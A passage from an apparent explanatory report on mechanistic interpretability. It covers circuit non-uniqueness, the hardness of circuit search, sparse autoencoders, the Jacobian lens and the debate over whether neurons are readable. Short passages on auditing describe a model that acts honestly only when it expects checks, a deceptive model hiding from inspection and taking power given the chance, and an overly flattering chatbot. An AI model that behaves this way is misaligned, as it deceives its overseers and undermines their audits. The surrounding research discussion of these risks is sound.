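There are 64 ways to choose which components to keep, and 16 of them still output b for every input. Five of those 16 contain no unnecessary components: component 1 by itself, and the four pairs that combine 2 or 3 with 4 or 5. Component 1 suggests that the network copies b and ignores a, while the pairs suggest that it takes a and flips it whenever a and b differ.

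Both explanations also give wrong predictions about removing components from the full network. If the network merely copied b through component 1, removing component 2 would make no difference, but doing so makes the network output 1 whenever a and b differ. If the network relied only on components 2 and 4, removing component 1 would make no difference, but the output becomes 0 for every input. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour perfectly in isolation and still lead an engineer to predict the effect of an intervention wrongly.

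Removing components one at a time doesn't reliably find the smallest circuit either. Components 1, 2 and 3 together output b, and removing any one of them breaks the behaviour, so the trio looks minimal. But removing both 2 and 3 leaves the behaviour intact. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found similar oddities in the formal criteria that researchers introduced for a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2. A circuit can satisfy all the criteria while containing a smaller circuit that also satisfies them, and removing components makes some incomplete circuits complete.

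Méloux and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in small networks trained to compute simple logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for it inside the network did not help either. More than one algorithm passed the intervention tests perfectly, and one algorithm could match several parts of the same network.

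A unique explanation may be unnecessary, since several explanations could meet Sharkey and colleagues' practical standard of understanding equally well. Sometimes the network contains redundant mechanisms, so more than one circuit correctly describes part of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a faithful explanation would also exclude many of the candidates, because it requires an explanation to match the model's activations at each step as well as its outputs.

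Non-uniqueness is therefore a small problem for a developer who wants a working intervention and can test it directly. It matters more to an auditor who wants to know why a model behaved well, because two explanations that fit every test may lead to different predictions about untested situations. For example, a model that answers honestly in every test might be honest in general or only when it expects somebody to check.

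### Searches that take too long

Even when a good explanation exists, finding it may take too much computing. A computer that tests a billion subsets of neurons per second could check every subset of a 30-neuron network in about a second, but a 100-neuron network would take it some 40 trillion years. Searching large networks therefore requires a faster method, which may not exist.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyzed the computational difficulty of many of the tasks that interpretability researchers set themselves. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of neurons and a main component of transformers. Several of their results concern NP-hard problems. No known method for solving such problems avoids explosive growth in running time in every case, and most computer scientists believe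 that none exists.

| What a researcher wants to know | For one given input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can a circuit of at most k neurons reproduce the output? | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | Hard (NP-complete) | Hard (NP-hard) |
| How many circuits of at most k neurons reproduce the output? | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-hard) |
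| Which circuit reproduces the output and has at least one neuron it cannot lose? | Fast (polynomial time) | Unknown |

The difficulty remains even if the network has few layers or the circuit has few neurons. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the hard searches easy either. For instance, if NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently, as is commonly believed, then no efficient method is guaranteed to find a circuit that is at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one.

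The argument against interpretability is that people can only use small explanations, no efficient method can always find the smallest ones, and inefficient methods are impractical for large networks. This argument relies heavily on a worst-case result, which means that every efficient method will fail on some networks. The result does not establish whether developers train such networks or how often they occur.

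The difference can be large for other NP-hard problems. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction, and finding the best one is NP-complete. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless reports that modern programs can find it within about ten minutes for thousands of examples with tens of yes-or-no variables. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using existing solvers for circuit searches too. They proved that the one-input searches can be translated into the satisfiability problem, a standard logic problem with excellent solvers. The searches that cover all inputs don't translate in this way.

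A weaker goal may also be enough. In the last row of the table, the researcher wants a circuit that works and one neuron that it cannot work without. The researcher puts the neurons in some order and removes half. If the behaviour remains, the researcher removes more; if it fails, the researcher puts some back. Repeated halving finds a point where removing one more neuron breaks the behaviour, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. Hadad and colleagues show that removing neurons one by one until every remaining neuron is essential can take a number of tests that grows with the square of the network's size, or up to around a trillion in this case. However, all the other neurons in the circuit found by the faster search may be superfluous.

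Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the field's uneven results. A popular automated method goes through a network's components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect. Because it runs quickly, it is unlikely to be solving the hard problem, but it is well suited to finding circuits with at least one essential part. The gap between finding a circuit that works for one input and finding one that works for all inputs may also explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set fail on other data.

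Hadad and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They connected a network and its candidate circuit to the same input, then used verification software to try to prove that no input in a given range makes their outputs differ by more than a set amount. On image networks commonly used in verification research, this method produced circuits with guarantees, while circuits found by ordinary sampling could fail after tiny changes to the image. But the guarantees cover only small regions around chosen images, and the networks are far smaller than a modern language model.

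Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks have the kind of structure that would make the general problem easy, and say the evidence so far suggests they don't. But they say that hardness "should not paralyze efforts". Their results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in any network. Most engineers don't need such a method, so the results matter more to anyone who hoped to base a safety guarantee on one.

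### Finding nothing is not proof

Suppose an auditor examines a model's features and circuits and finds no sign of deception. This does not prove that the model is safe, because the auditor has examined only some of the model's mechanisms and may have missed a deceptive one.

Enumerative safety would complete the search by listing every feature and checking each one for danger. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critique from the online AI safety community, argues that this plan is doomed. Because of superposition, an auditor would have to check directions instead of single neurons, and there are far too many directions to inspect. The critique's main objection, which would apply even to a complete list, is that danger usually comes from how parts work together and how the model interacts with the outside world. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a model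 that plans violence or to one that recognises weapons in order to refuse a request. A model that follows instructions from a book can do things that nobody could predict from its weights alone.

The critique also quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when the auditor inspects it. A cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may contain no plan for doing so, but might still take one if it arose.

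A clean audit result still has value, because it can lower the probability that a model is flawed. If 100 of 1,000 models have a certain flaw, an audit that detects it 80% of the time, with no false alarms, will pass 20 flawed models and all 900 sound ones. About 2% of the models that pass will have the flaw, compared with 10% of all the models. If the audit detects the flaw only 20% of the time, the figure is about 8%, and the audit has achieved very little. The value of a clean result therefore depends on the detection rate. Researchers can estimate this rate by planting flaws on purpose, but the estimate is reliable only to the extent that planted flaws resemble natural ones.

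In some narrow cases, researchers can prove an absence. Adolfi and colleagues show that, for a small group of neurons, researchers can efficiently determine whether a network's output would stay the same no matter which few neurons in the group were removed. The verification software that Hadad and colleagues used proves similar claims about ranges of inputs. Such proofs need an exact statement of what must not happen, and nobody has one for deception.

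A list of harmless mechanisms therefore cannot prove that a model is safe. The objection applies equally to behavioural tests, which also cover only a sample of situations, so it gives no reason to rely on them alone. An auditor who finds a harmful mechanism has still learned something important, no matter how much of the model remains unexplained.

### Accuracy and simplicity

Another doubt is that developers who insist on understanding their models will have to accept worse predictions, because the most accurate models are the most complex and so the hardest to understand. Caruana, in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, describes this as a trade-off that developers must often make. Deep networks and large collections of decision trees usually predict best, while small trees and simple weighted sums are easier to understand. Caruana worries that this trade-off limits the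 accuracy of models that can be used safely in fields such as healthcare, where doctors need to check a model before they trust it.

The best-known public argument about whether interpretability is necessary was the NeurIPS *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017). LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, denied that it was and put more weight on thorough testing. He pointed out that doctors had prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked. Caruana answered that some faults in the testing itself show up only if people can read the model. His example was a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowers it. Patients with asthma did survive more often in the data, but only because hospitals treated them more intensively.

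Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her argument starts from what statisticians call the Rashomon set, all the models whose error is close to the lowest achievable. For many datasets this set is large, and its models can otherwise differ greatly. The larger the set, the more likely it is to include simple models, so a developer can look for one there and lose almost no accuracy.

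To look for one, Rudin and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

average error + C × (number of leaves)

The leaves are the end points of a decision tree, and C is the penalty for each leaf. If C is 0.01, the tree gains another leaf only if that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On a standard test problem, an older method that built its tree one question at a time produced 16 leaves and was right on 69.4% of new cases. A method that searched for the best tree overall needed only 9 leaves and was right on 73.2%. The larger tree was less accurate because the older method had searched badly, so choosing the simpler tree did not reduce accuracy.

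Rudin and colleagues also discuss COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can require more than 130 pieces of information, and typing errors in them have affected people's sentences. It seems to be no more accurate than a small decision tree that uses a couple of variables.

In an interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin attributed the success of simple models to noise in the data. Whether a borrower repays a loan, for example, depends on many things that no form records, so the data cannot support a very complicated model. If a model is right about 70% of the time on 1,000 test cases, chance alone could move the result by nearly three percentage points either way. It is then practically impossible to tell whether a complex model that scores 70% is better than a simple one that scores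 69%. Rudin and collaborators have since proved, under fairly general conditions, that noise in the data lets simple models perform as well as complex ones.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) suggests that the belief in a trade-off persists because engineers write training methods as a balance between competing goals, then assume the same conflict must exist in the models.

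The reply is strongest for tables of data in which outcomes are noisy and each column is meaningful by itself, such as age, income or number of past strokes. Data on loans, criminal justice and much of medicine are like this. Images, sound and text are different, because a single pixel or word carries little information. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage there, but argue that developers can make them easier to interpret without losing accuracy, for instance by having them compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples. However, their evidence comes largely from image recognition, and only some of the steps in such a network can be interpreted.

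Language models are a harder case. Text is noisy too, but developers have trillions of tokens, which is enough to reveal very small differences between models. The scaling laws show that prediction keeps improving as models grow, so the models that tie for best are all large. Some may be organised more intelligibly than others, and Rudin's argument gives a reason to look for them, but not to expect one that a person could read like a decision tree.

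Rudin and colleagues want developers to build understandable models from the start, and they warn against explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation simpler than the model must sometimes disagree with it, since otherwise the developer could use the explanation instead. When the two disagree, the user cannot easily tell which is wrong. This criticism mainly targets methods that approximate a model from outside, but it also applies to mechanistic interpretability when a circuit reproduces only part of a network's behaviour.

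### The Bitter Lesson

Even if large networks can be understood, understanding them may not help people build better ones. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew what he called the Bitter Lesson from the history of AI: general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat systems designed around human knowledge. Some sceptics extend this to interpretability. They argue that if interpretability helps by letting people build their own insights into a network, a simpler design with more computing power will overtake that network.

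Potts replies that insight from interpretability need not lead to hand-built designs. His example is word order. A transformer compares tokens, but it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" unless it also receives information about the tokens' positions. Early transformers gave each token a code for its absolute position, such as first or fiftieth. A model trained this way on texts of up to 2,000 tokens had no learned code for position 5,000. Researchers who studied how transformers represent position identified such limits and developed better schemes, many of which use the distance between two tokens instead. These schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible. According to Potts, making the older models bigger would not have been enough, and the solution required no human knowledge about language.

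The example works, though Potts calls the research interpretability only in a broad sense. Like scaling laws and the transfer of learning rates, it helps developers get more out of a given amount of computing, so it fits Sutton's lesson. The lesson is a more serious problem for Goodfire's plan to choose which labelled features a model learns. If the labels leave out something useful, a competitor who lets the model learn everything may end up with a more capable model. But the lesson is about capability, and a developer might accept a weaker model to keep out a dangerous behaviour.

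A milder version of this doubt is that theory can wait. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun responded to a speaker who had compared machine learning to alchemy. LeCun agreed that understanding is good, but argued that in the history of technology, inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. Potts considers this a reasonable view for any one engineer but a poor one for the whole field, as if epidemiologists said they didn't need genetics. The two positions are compatible, because understanding can be valuable even if it tends to arrive late.

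Potts also rejects the idea that interpretability is by definition only analysis, arguing that the best techniques can improve models directly and listing several cases where Potts believes they have.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics that the gains so far seem to have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and careful software design. Potts's example of what interpretability has not yet done is the excessively flattering ChatGPT update, which Goodfire had used to show what it might do. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, studying the model's internals did not reveal the problem beforehand or help to fix it. Potts writes that anyone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should first fund large,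 varied teams of people and AI systems to attack it, and should also invest in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests will eventually start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

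## Measurements of how much of a network can be explained

One way to test whether people can understand large networks is to count how many of a network's parts anyone can explain. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and write a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers compared its predictions with the real activations. By the most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay by the researcher who started the project.

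Anthropic had a human rater score neurons from a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron.

A low score can mean that a neuron does several unrelated things, or that it does one thing and the tools were too weak to find it. In 2023 most of the field drew the first conclusion, because superposition predicts that most neurons take part in several features. Researchers therefore stopped studying neurons and trained sparse autoencoders to recover the features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which responded to things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater who did not know which items were features and which were neurons scored the features far higher.

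### What sparse autoencoders leave out

High scores for features say little about how much of the model the features cover. A sparse autoencoder replaces a set of activations x with an approximation x̂, which is a sum of feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, multiplied by their strengths f₁, f₂ and so on. In the original design, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance. The second term causes errors even when the autoencoder has found exactly the right direction. In the example with cats, contracts and violins, suppose only contracts are present, at strength 1. The autoencoder then minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, f is 0.9, so the approximation is 10% too weak. Later designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but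 they discard all the weaker ones.

Researchers measure the damage by running the model with x̂ in place of x and recording how much its loss rises. According to the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually raised the loss so much that the model was no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing circuits requires autoencoders at several layers at once, which can do more damage.

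Under the Chinchilla scaling formula, a small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing most of a model's training computation. When computation is split optimally between model size and data, the part of the loss above the floor of 1.69 is proportional to C^(−0.154), where C is the amount of training computation and 0.154 is αβ/(α + β). For a model with a loss of 2.0, an increase to 2.13 is therefore equivalent to losing 90% of its training computation, and an increase to 2.32 is equivalent to losing 99%.

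Papers often reported the share of loss recovered, which makes autoencoders look better. Suppose setting the layer's activations to zero would raise the loss from 2.0 to 10. An autoencoder that brings it back to 2.32 has recovered 96% of the difference, although by the scaling formula it has discarded 99% of the computing. A commenter on Bushnaq's post, leogao, called such figures misleadingly big for this reason. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but warned that the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find. He also guessed that autoencoders could be useful tools despite their errors.

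Even the part they do capture can be too much to read. Researchers at Anthropic report that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these concern syntax or the exact words the model used, which matter little to someone looking for dangerous behaviour.

### Tracing a computation through Claude

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used learned features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered individual prompts. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons that computed with features. For each prompt, they calculated how much every active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, then pruned the resulting diagram until a person could read it. Wherever the substitute differed from the real model, they added the difference as an error term, which kept the totals correct but left that part of the computation unexplained.

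The diagrams are hypotheses, which the researchers tested by intervening on the model's features. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is much better evidence than labeling the features, because the explanation predicted the effect of the intervention.

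The researchers judged that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also warned that the cases they published were successes, and that even in these the method captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The figure is therefore the share of prompts that yielded some insight, not the share of the model explained, and it depends on which prompts the researchers chose and what they found satisfying.

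### Reading unspoken steps with the Jacobian lens

Another approach reads what a model is working with at a given moment, without listing the model's parts. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, this list begins as a code for the token, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. An older tool, the logit lens, applies this conversion to the list at a middle layer. The result is unreliable if later layers change what the numbers stand for, because a number that stands for Texas at a middle layer may stand for something else at the end.

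The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2026, allows for the layers in between. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, each entry gives the change in one number at the end of the network for a small change in one number at the middle layer. If h is the residual stream at the middle layer, J is the Jacobian and U is the final conversion into scores, then, leaving aside a rescaling step:

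- Logit lens: scores = Uh
- Jacobian lens: scores = UJh

Suppose that h is (0, 1) and that the later layers swap the two numbers. The logit lens converts (0, 1) and gives the wrong concept. The Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so Jh is (1, 0), which the final conversion turns into the right concept. Real layers are more complicated than this, and the Jacobian, which is a table of rates of change, only approximates them.

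*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives a reason to expect such a tool to work. A model that solves a problem in several steps has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and the residual stream is the bottleneck between layers, so the results should appear there, probably as directions. To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, Anthropic's researchers replaced an intermediate concept that the model had not put into words, and the answer changed, as it had in the Dallas experiment.

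The lens's developers say that it accounts for less than a tenth of the overall activity in Claude's internal processing, and they ask what the rest does. Viswanath, a commenter on their work, studied this question in an open model, Llama-70B, by splitting the directions for various concepts into a part that the lens can read and a part that it cannot, then adding each to the model's activations. When only the unreadable part was added and the model was asked about it, the model never named the concept, although a separate tool that describes activations in words identified it nearly every time. Adding the unreadable part also raised the probability of the concept's token more than a billionfold, from a very low starting point. An auditor who relied on the lens alone would therefore miss activity that can have large effects.

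### The argument that neurons were readable all along

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues in an October 2026 essay that the field abandoned neurons by mistake. Cammarata had helped find the examples that convinced other researchers of superposition, and reinterprets them in the essay.

The most famous was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape they share. Another was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. In 2020 Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues presented this as the network storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. According to the essay, no later neuron reads that combination, and nobody has since published a second circuit with the same structure.

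The essay's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained new versions of the same size on the same data, with design changes that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then varied the network's size over a 300-fold range. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader concepts, such as cars in general, which divided into particular kinds of car in larger versions. This counts against the idea that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron when they run out of neurons, since the small versions should then have done so the most.

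This tests the superposition account, at least for one image network. However, a researcher with a hypothesis judged which neurons were "easily interpretable". Older networks may also be harder to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and compared its most important neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components accounted for more of what the network did, and participants in a user study found them easier to understand.

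The essay also explains why a neuron in a language model can look incoherent when it isn't. During training, a neuron extends to things related to what it already detects, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call them unrelated. Some of the apparent incoherence also came from the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have several other functions, but often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding words.

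In recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and outputs SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU is a smooth version of the zero threshold. Strongly positive and strongly negative outputs can mean different things, so Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. The essay's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, in which Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

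These figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, which may or may not count as one function. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises against relying on the exact number. The interpretable shares of 1.7% and 90%, reported three years apart, are also not directly comparable. The first is for GPT-2 XL and depends on how well a description predicted activations, while the second is for a much newer model and depends on whether an auditor saw one main function.

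### Testing what neurons do

Others had returned to neurons before Cammarata. The research lab Transluce had already automatically described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. A Transluce team, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), then compared neurons directly with sparse autoencoders in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder. This let them trace circuits through the neurons themselves, without a substitute network and the error it introduces.

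In November 2026 Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper on a different open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested for three problems that could have made neurons useless. A neuron might matter only as part of a group, respond to too many things for a short description, or have no description precise enough to predict its behaviour.

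The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token, and the loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its rare strong activations, in the top or bottom 3%. The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

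For the third test, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and other models tried to use it:

- Given a passage of text, a judge model predicted from the description whether the neuron would fire, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and inserted the simulated values, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
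- A model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most demanding of these because the model has to run on values simulated from the explanation. If switching off a neuron causes a repairable increase of 0.010 in the loss, the simulated values undo about 0.007 of it. This is a big improvement on the OpenAI project, which used the same idea.

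The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Random text is an easy comparison, since a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a recipe than from a passage about Utah. The figure is also less useful when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether it fires or not. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 49,950 others, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be right.

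The 2.9% figure also looks different once it is converted into computing. As an illustration, assume that the model started with a loss of 2.0 and follows the Chinchilla formula. A rise of 2.9% takes the loss to 2.058, and the part above the floor from 0.31 to 0.368. The equivalent cut in training computation is

(0.368 / 0.31)^(1/0.154) ≈ 3

so removing the weak activations would cost about as much as training with a third of the computing. The answer depends heavily on the assumed loss. Starting from 2.5 the cut would be less than twofold, and starting from 1.8 it would be more than twelvefold. Qwen's developers also used different data and a different vocabulary from Chinchilla's, so the true floor could be elsewhere. Even a threefold cut compares well with Bushnaq's tenfold or hundredfold for an autoencoder at one layer, although the models differ. But an activation that survives the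 cut keeps its exact value, whether or not anybody can say what it means. The test shows that the model can manage with fewer neurons per token, which makes the job of explaining it smaller without doing any of it.

### How the task grows with the model

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model, a mixture of experts. Its neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. One shared expert processes every token, and the test left it untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding the smallest share of each model's neurons needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

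In every family of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% for the smallest model to 21.5% for the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
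| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need about 39 hours to go through the neurons that the smallest Gemma model uses for one token, and 33 days without a break for the largest model. Goodfire has AI agents do the reading instead, and its paper shows that they can do much of it one neuron at a time. Someone still has to combine several hundred thousand correct descriptions into an account of what the model is doing.

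The Goodfire result is also less striking when inneratom-ai includes the shared expert. The original rule then keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons rather than 7.8%, though 12% would be enough to stay within the same loss if all the neurons were ranked together. The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens they received. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, and it plans a separate test of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

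### What remains of superposition

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated things even when the network has enough neurons for every concept. Suppose a network with two neurons represents cats as (0.7, 0.7) and cars as (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron outputs 0.7 for both, but the two directions are perpendicular, so the next layer can read each concept without interference from the other. Rotating the coordinates would give each concept its own axis. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't prove that a network uses superposition, which means representing more concepts than it has neurons.

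Researchers usually label a neuron by what makes it fire, but its effect on the model may be simpler. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to read these outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to the writer of the fourth Gospel and to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in both cases it adds "John". Its automated description, which covers only what activates it, doesn't mention the name.

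Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts seem to be spread across many neurons, since researchers usually have to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The 1% figure is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that neurons mix unrelated concepts. However, the study counted concepts added at the same moment, so a neuron could still do one job in one context and an unrelated job in another. In a post on safety, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

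Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream but not in its neurons. One reason is that the residual stream has to compress what the neurons add to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons for each number. Another reason is that overlapping features produce false readings, which would become too large if features overlapped in every part of the network. Linsefors also cites a method that divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. It found fewer active components than neurons, but superposition in the neurons should produce more.

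If this is right, sparse autoencoders can still be useful even if neurons are readable. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, takes a similar view in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He forecasts that researchers will need different tools for neurons, the residual stream and attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The neuron counts all exclude attention. In the Dallas question, attention has to bring "capital" and "Dallas" together before any neuron can respond to both, so even a perfect list of neurons would omit a necessary step.

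### How 90% and 0.01% can both be defended

Several researchers thought the reaction to Cammarata's essay went beyond what the evidence supported. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three objections. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

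Tigges and colleagues have since answered part of Potts's objection by replacing a hunch about neurons with measurements. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things, so the gap between them is harder to close with data. Even 100% would be defensible by a loose enough standard because, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes, researchers already know the exact arithmetic of every neuron.

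Cammarata's 90% is the share of parts that have a recognisable job. Understanding how a model works also requires knowing what the parts do together, and there are far more combinations than parts. The 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs. If researchers had labelled 90% of the neurons and explained ten million pairs, they would have explained less than 0.01% of the pairs. This calculation only illustrates how quickly the percentage falls when the unit changes from a neuron to an interaction. Hilton did not reach the figure this way, most pairs of neurons hardly affect each other, and many important computations involve more than two neurons.

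Even in the six-component network from Hadad and colleagues, a perfect label for every component does not reveal what removing one will do. Labels can also mislead in large models. Researchers at Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they steered with it. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features appeared to be about blue, but a closer look showed that one was not specific to blue. Nobody could have told from the labels alone which feature produced the answer. A plausible label is also weak evidence that a network has learned anything, since researchers have found interpretable-looking features even in networks with random weights.

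Cammarata accepts some of this. According to the news summary, Cammarata thinks some readers have taken the claims too far and considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The essay's narrower, practical claim is that researchers can run experiments on the network itself without first training a second one to untangle it. The evidence for this is fairly good in open models, and skipping the second network should make interpretability research cheaper and remove one source of error. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the claim holds for their models. The same post recalls that the field set out to anticipate problems before they appeared. To do that, researchers need descriptions that hold on inputs unlike any they used to write them.

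Two of the largest interpretability teams no longer have a complete account of a model as their main goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that its team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could test directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable parts. The Anthropic team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including some that studies models at coarser levels than their individual components.

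## Case histories of models improved by studying their internals

Engineers can improve a network without fully understanding it. One odd pattern in the activations may be enough if it reveals a fixable fault. Potts lists such cases in response to the claim that interpretability never improves anything. The list starts with an image classifier from 2013 and includes work that has since shaped released language models.

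### An image classifier with a faulty first layer

The image network AlexNet slides small filters across a picture. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. In the first layer, the filters are 11 pixels square and move 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride.

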